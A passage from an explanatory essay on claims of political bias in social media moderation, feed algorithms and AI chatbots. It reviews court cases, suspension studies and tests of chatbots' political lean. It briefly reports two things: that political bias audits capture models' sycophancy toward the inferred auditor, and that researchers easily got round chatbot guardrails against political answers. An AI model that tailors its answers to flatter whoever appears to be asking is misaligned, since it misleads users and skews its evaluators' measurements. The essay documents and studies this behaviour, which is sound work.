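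The Texas case has moved more slowly. The Fifth Circuit sent it back to the trial court in November 2024 to gather facts about how platforms rank and remove posts. In August 2025 the associations filed a new complaint, along with a brief asking the judge to decide what HB 20 covers before the parties exchanged evidence (NetChoice and CCIA, 2025). The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing at the end of November 2025. According to NetChoice, the Supreme Court's decision left the injunction against the law in place.

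### When does government pressure become censorship?

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals, including three doctors, sued Biden officials, alleging that they had pressured platforms to take down posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A federal judge in Louisiana largely accepted their account in 2023 and restricted officials' contacts with platforms. The Fifth Circuit narrowed his order, and the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision 6–3 in June 2024.

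The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order covering future conduct, the plaintiffs had to link officials' pressure to the removal of their own posts and show a substantial risk that this would happen again. The majority accepted that officials "played a role" in some moderation decisions but found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that platforms had removed COVID-19 posts long before the officials became involved, according to ABA Journal's *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says*. She also called many of the trial judge's findings "clearly erroneous".

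Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one plaintiff, Jill Hines, a health activist whose Facebook posts and groups had been restricted, had shown enough to sue. He argued that Facebook could not treat White House demands as mere advice, because officials could seek to remove its legal protection from liability for users' posts or pursue it under antitrust law. In July 2021, days after Biden said that platforms were "killing people", his communications director did say that the White House was reviewing whether they should be legally accountable for false posts. The majority never decided whether this pressure amounted to coercion, so the ruling left open whether the officials had acted unlawfully.

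On March 23, 2026, the Trump administration settled the case by agreeing to a consent decree, which a court can enforce. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that the decree binds only the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency. They may not threaten five named platforms to get the plaintiffs' lawful speech suppressed, but they may still tell a platform that a post is false. The decree lasts ten years, according to Blaze Media's *Biden's COVID censorship machine takes a hit*.

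Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, presented the settlement as proof of government censorship. The subheading of his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) says that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". The decree contains no such finding and, as DiResta quotes it, "shall not be construed as evidence or as an admission". She argues that by 2026 the government's lawyers wanted the plaintiffs' story to prevail. DiResta has a stake in the dispute because she worked at a Stanford research centre that the plaintiffs accused of joining in the censorship, but the decree's wording supports her on the absence of a finding.

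The administration settled two similar suits that spring. One, by The Daily Wire and other plaintiffs, concerned State Department support for firms that rate news sites. The other was *Berenson v. Biden*, whose settlement the U.S. Department of Justice announced in May in *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden Administration's Alleged Social Media* (2026).

Officials of both parties have pressured technology companies. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of immigration agents, after Trump's Justice Department demanded it. The *Murthy* decree would not prevent another such demand, because it does not bind that department.

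### Private power and compelled speech

Critics can object that a few companies govern public debate, even when no government pressures them. Nobody elected the people who write the rules, and a banned speaker cannot appeal to an independent court. People with no sympathy for Trump can share this objection. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called Twitter's ban of him "problematic" because she thought legislators, not company managers, should set the limits of free expression. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, defended the decision but called the precedent dangerous.

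Defenders of the Texas and Florida laws argue that the largest platforms should be treated like telephone companies, which must serve customers whatever their opinions. They have some legal precedent, as the Congressional Research Service notes, because the Supreme Court once let a state require a shopping centre to admit students who were handing out pamphlets. But the Court has also let the organisers of a parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. A curated feed is more like the parade, because the platform chooses and orders what people see, whereas shoppers would be unlikely to mistake a student's pamphlet for the owner's opinion.

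The strongest reply is that forcing a company to carry speech is itself state control of speech. Under these laws, state officials and courts would decide which removals are biased. Goldman, in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, goes further and accuses the two legislatures of trying to censor the platforms. Hinkle wrote that the Florida governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks show "rather clearly" that the law was meant to curb a supposed liberal bias. The legislators also gave special privileges to political candidates, and most legislators are candidates themselves. Requiring viewpoint neutrality would have drawbacks for users too, since a platform that allowed posts condemning Nazism might have to carry posts praising it.

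This reply is persuasive against laws that dictate what a feed contains, but it does not address the lack of an appeal. Procedural duties interfere less with editorial judgement. The Eleventh Circuit found that Florida could probably require platforms to publish their standards and announce changes to them, but not to explain each removal. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and gives users the right to complain to the platform, then take the dispute to an outside body. Jordan's committee has attacked that law as foreign censorship, arguing that European regulators can use it to press American companies to remove lawful posts.

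## Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes on social media

Disputed cases such as Trump's ban can reveal what a few executives were thinking, but not how a platform treats millions of ordinary accounts. Studies that count punishments across many accounts mostly support one of the critics' claims, that platforms have punished conservatives more often than progressives. Whether this also supports the second premise depends on what caused the difference.

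A platform treats users unequally if it punishes the same act differently depending on the politics of the person who did it. Its outcomes are unequal if it punishes one side more often than the other. The second premise is that the staff's politics are to blame, which makes it a claim about treatment, but critics usually defend it by pointing to outcomes.

### Three ways to get the same gap

Suppose a platform bans sharing false news, and 20% of its conservative users and 5% of its progressive users break the rule. If moderators who don't know anyone's politics suspend one offender in ten, they will suspend 2% of the conservatives and 0.5% of the progressives. Conservatives are then four times as likely to be suspended, even though the moderators enforced the rule fairly.

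Biased moderators could produce the same figures. If 10% of each group broke the rule, and the moderators suspended one conservative offender in five but one progressive offender in twenty, the suspension rates would again be 2% and 0.5%.

A slanted definition of the offence could also produce unequal suspension rates. Suppose that 20% of conservatives and 20% of progressives share false stories, but the company's rule covers only certain subjects, such as vaccines and election fraud. All the conservatives who share false stories do so on those subjects, but only a quarter of the progressives do. If moderators suspend one rule-breaker in ten, they will remove 2% of conservatives and 0.5% of progressives. An auditor who checked the moderators' work would find nothing wrong, because the bias is in the rule itself.

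Equal outcomes would not prove fairness either. In the first example, the moderators could suspend 1% of each group only by punishing one in twenty conservative offenders and one in five progressive offenders. A critic therefore needs to know how often each group breaks the rule and who decided what the rule covers.

### Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* in which Mosleh and four colleagues tried to measure users' behaviour as well as their punishment. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly chose 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 at least once and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a 4.4-fold difference.

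The researchers also examined the news links that each user had shared before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, divided equally among mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake sites. Many conservatives think that fact-checkers lean left, so the team also collected ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between the parties. By those ratings, the median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* Trump supporters still shared far more of these links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced panel also rated some conservative outlets, including the New York Post and the Daily Mail, relatively highly.

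Co-author David Rand of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes a further step in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), a collection of replies from scholars. The team simulated policies that suspended users based only on the quality of the news they shared. These policies also suspended Trump supporters at much higher rates. This result illustrates the first of the three explanations above with real data instead of invented percentages.

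The simulation shows that neutral rules could have produced a large gap, but not that Twitter's rules were neutral. Twitter never disclosed why it suspended each account. The nine months also include Twitter's mass closure of accounts after the Capitol riot, so many of the Trump supporters may have lost their accounts for reasons unrelated to news links. A chart from the study, reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and content moderation*, describes political orientation as "not a unique predictor of getting suspended". Other things about an account also predicted suspension, but politics and link quality are so closely related that it is hard to tell which of them Twitter was responding to. Mosleh and his colleagues accept this and say that their results do not rule out some bias.

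The same difficulty arises in research on Facebook. David Broniatowski of George Washington University told Jackson that Facebook's misinformation policies removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. Vaccine-sceptical posts were more likely to come from the right, so the policies probably affected conservatives more. Facebook also seems to have removed some accurate pro-vaccine content, and Broniatowski attributes the pattern to careless enforcement rather than political targeting.

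### Who decides what counts as misinformation?

Critics of these studies have a good objection, which Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University put to Jackson. If the people who classify misinformation are biased, then researchers who rely on their classifications will find no bias in enforcement, however slanted the whole system is. The worry has some basis. Another contributor, Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a 2023 Harvard survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left.

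The ratings from panels of ordinary people partly answer this objection, because Republicans themselves distrusted the sites that Trump supporters were sharing. But the panels rated whole websites, and an unreliable website can publish a true story. People can also agree that a site is unreliable without agreeing that a company should punish anyone who links to it. The Conversation's *It's not just about facts* reports that Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether platforms should remove misinformation, apart from any dispute over which posts are false.

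The timing may also matter. Reason points out that in late 2020 Trump's supporters had a false story about a stolen election to share, whereas after the 2016 election Democrats were probably sharing dubious excuses for their defeat. A rule that a company writes in response to one such episode will mostly affect one party's supporters. However, Mosleh and his colleagues found the same association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other data sets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, so the 2020 election can't be the whole explanation.

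Community Notes, which X uses instead of professional fact-checkers, provides a better test. Any user who joins the programme can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other participants vote on whether the note is helpful. A "bridging" algorithm uses past votes to estimate which participants tend to disagree, and publishes a note only if people on both sides of that divide find it helpful. This makes it hard for X's staff or one party's supporters to get a note published on their own.

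Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note. They wrote 70% of the posts whose notes the system rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. With other ways of classifying posters, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.1.

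Notes on Republicans' posts succeeded more often than notes on Democrats' posts (10.4% against 6.8%). This suggests that even if too many Democrats were volunteering, they weren't proposing notes on Republican posts mainly for partisan reasons. Partisan notes should have failed when they needed votes from the other side, as most notes on Joe Biden's posts did. Users proposed 1,011 notes on his posts, and only 13 succeeded. Republicans had written 82% of the misleading posts about health, where the gap between the parties was widest, and 64% of those about the economy, where it was narrowest.

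Evidence conflicts on whether Republicans were simply writing more of the posts. Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 posts and concluded that Democrats still wrote more than Republicans after Elon Musk bought the platform. But *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) reports that posting on the site had flipped from heavily Democratic to Republican by 2024. If this is right, part of the 2.3 ratio reflects how much each side posted. Republicans would need to have written about 70% of partisan posts to explain all of it, and that would still not explain why notes on their posts succeeded more often.

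The results therefore make it hard to argue that the difference in behaviour is just a product of left-leaning fact-checkers' judgments. They are weaker evidence about how Twitter's staff acted in 2020, because they come from a different period and procedure. A note also leaves the post up, so agreement that a post is misleading is weak evidence that its author deserved a suspension.

Commercial motives, as well as staff politics, could slant a rule. Daniel Kreiss of the University of North Carolina argues (in Jackson) that if platforms remove more material from the right, they do it because they think that material drives customers away. A rule that a company wrote to please advertisers could affect conservatives more, even if all its staff voted Republican.

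### What X's feed did to users' opinions

Platforms control what people see mostly by ranking posts rather than removing them. A feed algorithm determines which posts appear near the top of each user's screen, and it can place a post far down the feed without anyone noticing. If staff at these firms wanted to help one side, ranking would be more powerful and less visible than removal.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on ranking that the researchers ran without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between "For you", whose posts an algorithm selects and orders, and "Following", which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they were using, and randomly assigned each of them to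 one of the two. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Random assignment created two comparisons. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them had to switch to the algorithmic feed. About 3,760 others had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them had to switch to the chronological one. The figures below are from the final survey, except for the last row, which covers participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

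| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
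| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right by 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities and 5.5 points on the investigations of Trump. Both effects are statistically significant but imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 1 point to 9 or 10. Neither party identification nor hostility towards the other party changed. The movement seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

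Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these measures. No participant went through both changes, so the result does not show that people moved right and then failed to move back. The people whose algorithm was switched off had been using it since before the study began, for an unknown length of time.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is in the last row of the table. The algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, some users followed them, and those accounts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. Long-time users of the algorithm would already have followed such accounts, so switching it off would change little. The table fits this explanation, because on most measures people who had just switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along. But users who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in temperament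 from those who accept the default. The researchers got the same results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for personality.

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, to show what the algorithm was promoting. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were much more common in both feeds, but their share differed less, at 33.0% of the algorithmic feed and 32.0% of the chronological one. The largest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Political activists' share was 27.3% in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one.

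X's algorithm could have had this effect without anyone at the company favouring conservatives. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was selecting for popularity. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says that it promotes engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. On this view, the change in opinion is a by-product of competing for attention. The experiment can't distinguish this from deliberate tuning, because users would see the same posts either way.

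### Why Facebook's experiments found no effect

The best earlier evidence suggested that feed algorithms hardly affect political opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

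*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes related experiments on Facebook that had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Another cut the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance.

The Facebook and X results are compatible. Guess and colleagues only tested switching the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, and switching it off had no effect on X either. Nobody has published an experiment that switches Facebook's algorithm on for people who have never used it, so it could still have an effect like the one on X. The platforms also differ, since politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook.

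The Facebook study has another weakness, which it did not report. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment was running at the time, so its baseline was not Facebook's usual algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. Readers of the original study could have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, when much of that protection may have been temporary.

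The changes weaken the study's findings about what people saw more than its findings about what they thought. But they show how a company can alter an experiment without telling readers. Meta had also helped choose the research questions. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

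### Twitter before and after Musk

X's feed tilts conservative, and Twitter's own researchers had found a similar tilt before Musk owned the company. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) used this group to measure how much the algorithm increased the audience of posts by 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means a party's posts reached the same share of users on both feeds, and 100% means they reached twice as large a share on the ranked feed.

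In six of the seven countries, including the United States, the algorithm amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Germany there was no significant difference. Among American news outlets, the algorithm amplified right-leaning ones slightly more than left-leaning ones, and the size of the gap depended on whose ratings of the outlets the researchers used.

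The result does not hold for individual politicians, whose amplification was not significantly associated with their party. The party and individual results can differ because a party's reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Two politicians add less to their party's total audience if their extra readers are the same people than if they are different people. The party result therefore does not mean that Twitter boosted each Republican more than each Democrat.

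This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the second premise. Twitter employees' political donations went overwhelmingly to Democrats in the 2020 election cycle, but that year the company's algorithm gave the larger boost to the right. The staff may not have intended this or known about it, because the algorithm learned from users' behaviour. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, could not explain why the right got the larger boost. Andrew Guess suggested to Jackson that conservative movements may have been better at using the platform.

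But the study covers only ranking. Moderators apply rules by hand and have more opportunity to act on their own views, so a company could treat conservatives unfairly when suspending accounts while its algorithm favoured them in the feed.

The tilt toward right-leaning posts persisted after Twitter was sold. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the feeds that X showed to accounts with different political leanings. Political posts were 14.2% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Right-leaning posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed, whatever the account's politics, but left-leaning posts were not. This suggests that X was not simply showing people more of what they already agreed with.

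It is less clear whether Musk made the tilt stronger. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, told Jackson that the bias has become more extreme since Musk took over. But the 2020 study measured the audience of politicians' posts, while the later ones counted posts in users' feeds, so their figures can't be compared directly. The platform also lost Democrats and kept its Republicans over those four years, according to *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024*. An algorithm that promotes whatever its users like would then promote more conservative posts, even if nobody had changed its code.

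Musk could also shift attention on the site by using it himself. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which covers the period before Twitter became X, found that he interacted with right-leaning accounts more than expected by chance, and with left-leaning accounts less. Replies from an account with so many followers can make other accounts more prominent, which in turn helps the people those accounts interact with.

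Twitter's change of owner is weak evidence about the effect of staff politics, because the owner, the staff, the rules and the users all changed at about the same time. Musk dismissed much of the workforce within weeks of buying the company. He also restored banned accounts, which shows that an owner can overrule the staff, but not how much employees' views had mattered under owners who didn't intervene.

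### What outsiders can't see

To test for unequal treatment directly, researchers would need a sample of posts that moderators had reviewed, including those they left up. A politically balanced panel could then judge each post against the company's rule without knowing its author or the moderators' decision. If moderators had punished conservatives more often than progressives for posts the panel considered equally bad, that would prove the unequal treatment critics allege. No platform has published such a sample. Researchers outside the companies can see that an account has disappeared, but not which post led to its removal, who reported the post, or how many similar posts moderators left up.

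Ranking is only slightly more open. X published part of its recommendation code in March 2023, which, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), made the system publicly auditable. It released a newer version in January 2026, but Dataconomy reported that researchers considered it redacted and of little use for understanding how the system works. Code alone would not show what an algorithm promotes, because that also depends on the data it learns from. Companies can also change their algorithms at any time, and Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register even significant changes. A firm that knew researchers were studying its feed could improve it just for the duration of the study.

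European law partly solves this problem, but the United States has no equivalent. Anna Lenhart of George Washington University explains in Jackson that the Digital Services Act has produced a public database of the reasons platforms give for their moderation decisions. The database leaves out the posts and accounts concerned, so researchers can't use it to tell whether two people received different punishments for the same act. But the law also lets researchers apply for internal data to study risks to freedom of expression, which could include whether a platform enforces its rules more harshly against one side.

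## Political lean in AI models and how it is measured

Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and read every answer, whereas they cannot inspect a platform's moderation decisions. Academics, journalists and AI companies have tested chatbots this way, and most have found a lean to the left. They disagree about its size, largely because they measure different things.

To test a model for political lean on the death penalty, a researcher can make it choose between keeping and abolishing the punishment. She can also let it answer freely and check whether the answer includes arguments from one side or both, or request an essay for each side and compare their quality. Another method is to show an answer to Democrats and Republicans and ask whether they find it slanted. A model that picks abolition whenever it has to choose, but writes two equally good essays, would fail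 the forced-choice test and pass the essay test.

### Making the model choose

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website turns the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian. Both run from −10 to +10. Researchers test a model by giving it the propositions one at a time and scoring its choices as if a person had made them.

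Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave the quiz to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six scored on the left. They also compared the models with real voters, using 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes 60% of the time is 20 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, so it is closer to the Democrats. The study's measure, the Wasserstein distance, extends this idea to questions with several ordered answers. The models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

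These results are sensitive to details unrelated to politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass to eight models from the Gemma and Qwen families in 14 languages. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer labels, option order and other features. On average, most of the models scored as left-libertarian, but the scores were significantly affected by the instruction wording, the language, the answer format and whether the model reasoned in prose before choosing. A single run of the quiz is therefore poor evidence of a model's political lean.

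A score near zero is also hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues worked out the website's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 the social score and one neither. Based on their figures, a model answering at random would usually score within about two points of the economic centre. The smallest models they tested scored close to the centre, possibly because they were barely responding to the content of the propositions.

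Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found similar instability on subjects outside American politics. They asked nine models about 24 issues, such as Kashmir and Crimea, in five ways, including reversing the question, supplying an opposing argument, and translating the prompt. Models kept the same position throughout in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Translation had the most effect. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

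Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions about politics, and many chatbots try to avoid taking sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most of the seven chatbots it tested had guardrails against political answers, but that researchers could easily get round them, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A quiz that gets round a guardrail may reveal a tendency that ordinary users would rarely see.

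### Voting on parliamentary motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on motions that real parties had voted on, rather than on a quiz. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the persuasive preamble from each motion, leaving the proposed action, and told the models to vote for or against it.

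Political scientists rate European parties on an economic scale and a cultural one. Chen and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes to place the models on the same scales. To check the formula, they left out one party at a time, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the missing party's ratings. Votes alone accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings.

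The models clustered on the centre-left, well away from conservative and far-right parties. In Norway they were close to the main progressive parties, but in the Netherlands they matched the centre-left only on economics. On culture they were nearer to the Christian Democrats than to the progressive parties. Chen and colleagues also tested for entity bias, which is a change in a model's output caused by a party's name rather than the content of a motion. They found this bias against right-wing conservative parties in all three countries.

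This method covers far more issues than a quiz, and nobody selected the motions to make a point about AI. But a model that tends to say "for" will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, regardless of topic. The formula is also based on only 9 to 15 parties per country. Most of the models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, were small and old by the time the study appeared, so it is better evidence that the lean appears across countries than of how current chatbots behave.

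### What readers perceive

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025) was designed to be closer to ordinary use. The models answered questions in prose, and readers compared pairs of answers and judged their slant, making 180,126 judgements in all. Republicans and Democrats alike saw a left-leaning slant on most of the questions. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

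*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. They rated the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek as close to neutral on average, and those from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning.

Republicans might see a left-wing slant in anything they disagree with, so the Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence. Democrats perceived less slant but still saw it in models from seven of the eight companies. When the researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models, according to Free Systems.

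Readers can also mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. Westwood and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because they chose questions that depend on values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. They also found that when models were told to be neutral, their answers were more ambivalent and readers perceived less slant. The slant readers perceive in the default answers is therefore not fixed.

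### One side's arguments or both

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same questions to six newer models. A reporter, Schaul, marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both, instead of surveying readers. He asked each question five times to check that the answers were consistent. He also limited each answer to 30 words, while the original study had allowed longer ones.

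OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to 30 questions, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answer accounts for about three percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. GPT-5.5 gave one purely right-leaning answer, and Gemini gave none.

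OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test on two of the models. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar. The author then removed the constraints one by one:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
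|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The "fringe" questions include whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably say no. The rerun kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

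The rerun shows that the Post's headline figure greatly overstates how often GPT-5.5 ignores one side in ordinary use. But the word limit explains only why the answers were one-sided, not why GPT-5.5 presented the left's side alone in 24 answers and the right's in one. Part of that imbalance comes from the fringe questions, where the left-leaning answer is the popular one. The rest suggests that the model usually presents the left's side when there is room for only one.

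### One answer, two scores

Mentioning both sides is also a generous standard for balance. Imagine that someone asks whether the federal minimum wage should rise, and a model replies:

"Supporters say a higher minimum wage would lift many workers out of poverty. Opponents warn that it could cost jobs, especially at small businesses. On balance, a gradual increase seems the better policy."

The Post's method scores this answer as balanced because it contains an argument from each side. A method that measured which side an answer favors would score it as left-leaning because of its last sentence. The Post's method would give the same score to an answer that ended by opposing any increase. A model could therefore endorse the left's position on every question and still get a perfect score for balance.

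The answer is 33 words long, three words over the limit in the Post's test. To shorten it, a model could cut the sentence about opponents and keep the recommendation. The Post's method would then count the answer as purely left-leaning, even though the model's view of the minimum wage had not changed.

Real answers show the same disagreement between methods. For the LessWrong post, two newer AI models rescored the answers to the questions left after the fringe ones were removed. GPT-5.5 had given left-leaning arguments alone in 15.8% of its answers, but the new scores showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0% and 29.5%. The two models also judged each answer overall, and placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly on the left.

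### Mirrored requests and the companies' own tests

AI companies prefer to test whether a model treats users on both sides equally. Anthropic has published such results for each of its models since February 2025. Its method, Paired Prompts, sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions and compares the responses. The November 2025 version used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. An AI grader checked whether the model helped both sides equally well, acknowledged counterarguments, or refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

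These high scores are compatible with the left-leaning results of the other tests. A lawyer can argue either side of a case well and still have an opinion about who should win. Equal treatment matters most to people who use a chatbot to draft speeches or essays, and less to people who ask it what to think.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a broader test, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one, such as a prompt that begins "Our country is being invaded". A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

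- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI's test for political bias scores a model's answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored at worst 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to show objectivity did not score zero. The test leaves out web search, so it does not cover how a chatbot chooses sources when it looks up the news.

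Using AI to grade AI lets companies run these tests cheaply and often, but the graders may share the bias they are meant to detect. Hall argues in the Free Systems article that companies should not grade themselves, and reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but 2.0% of far-right content. Grading also varies between models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that Claude was stricter than GPT-5 about pairs in which both sides got help but one got a more persuasive answer. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries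 to measure bot bias* (2025) reported.

### Answers change with who is asking

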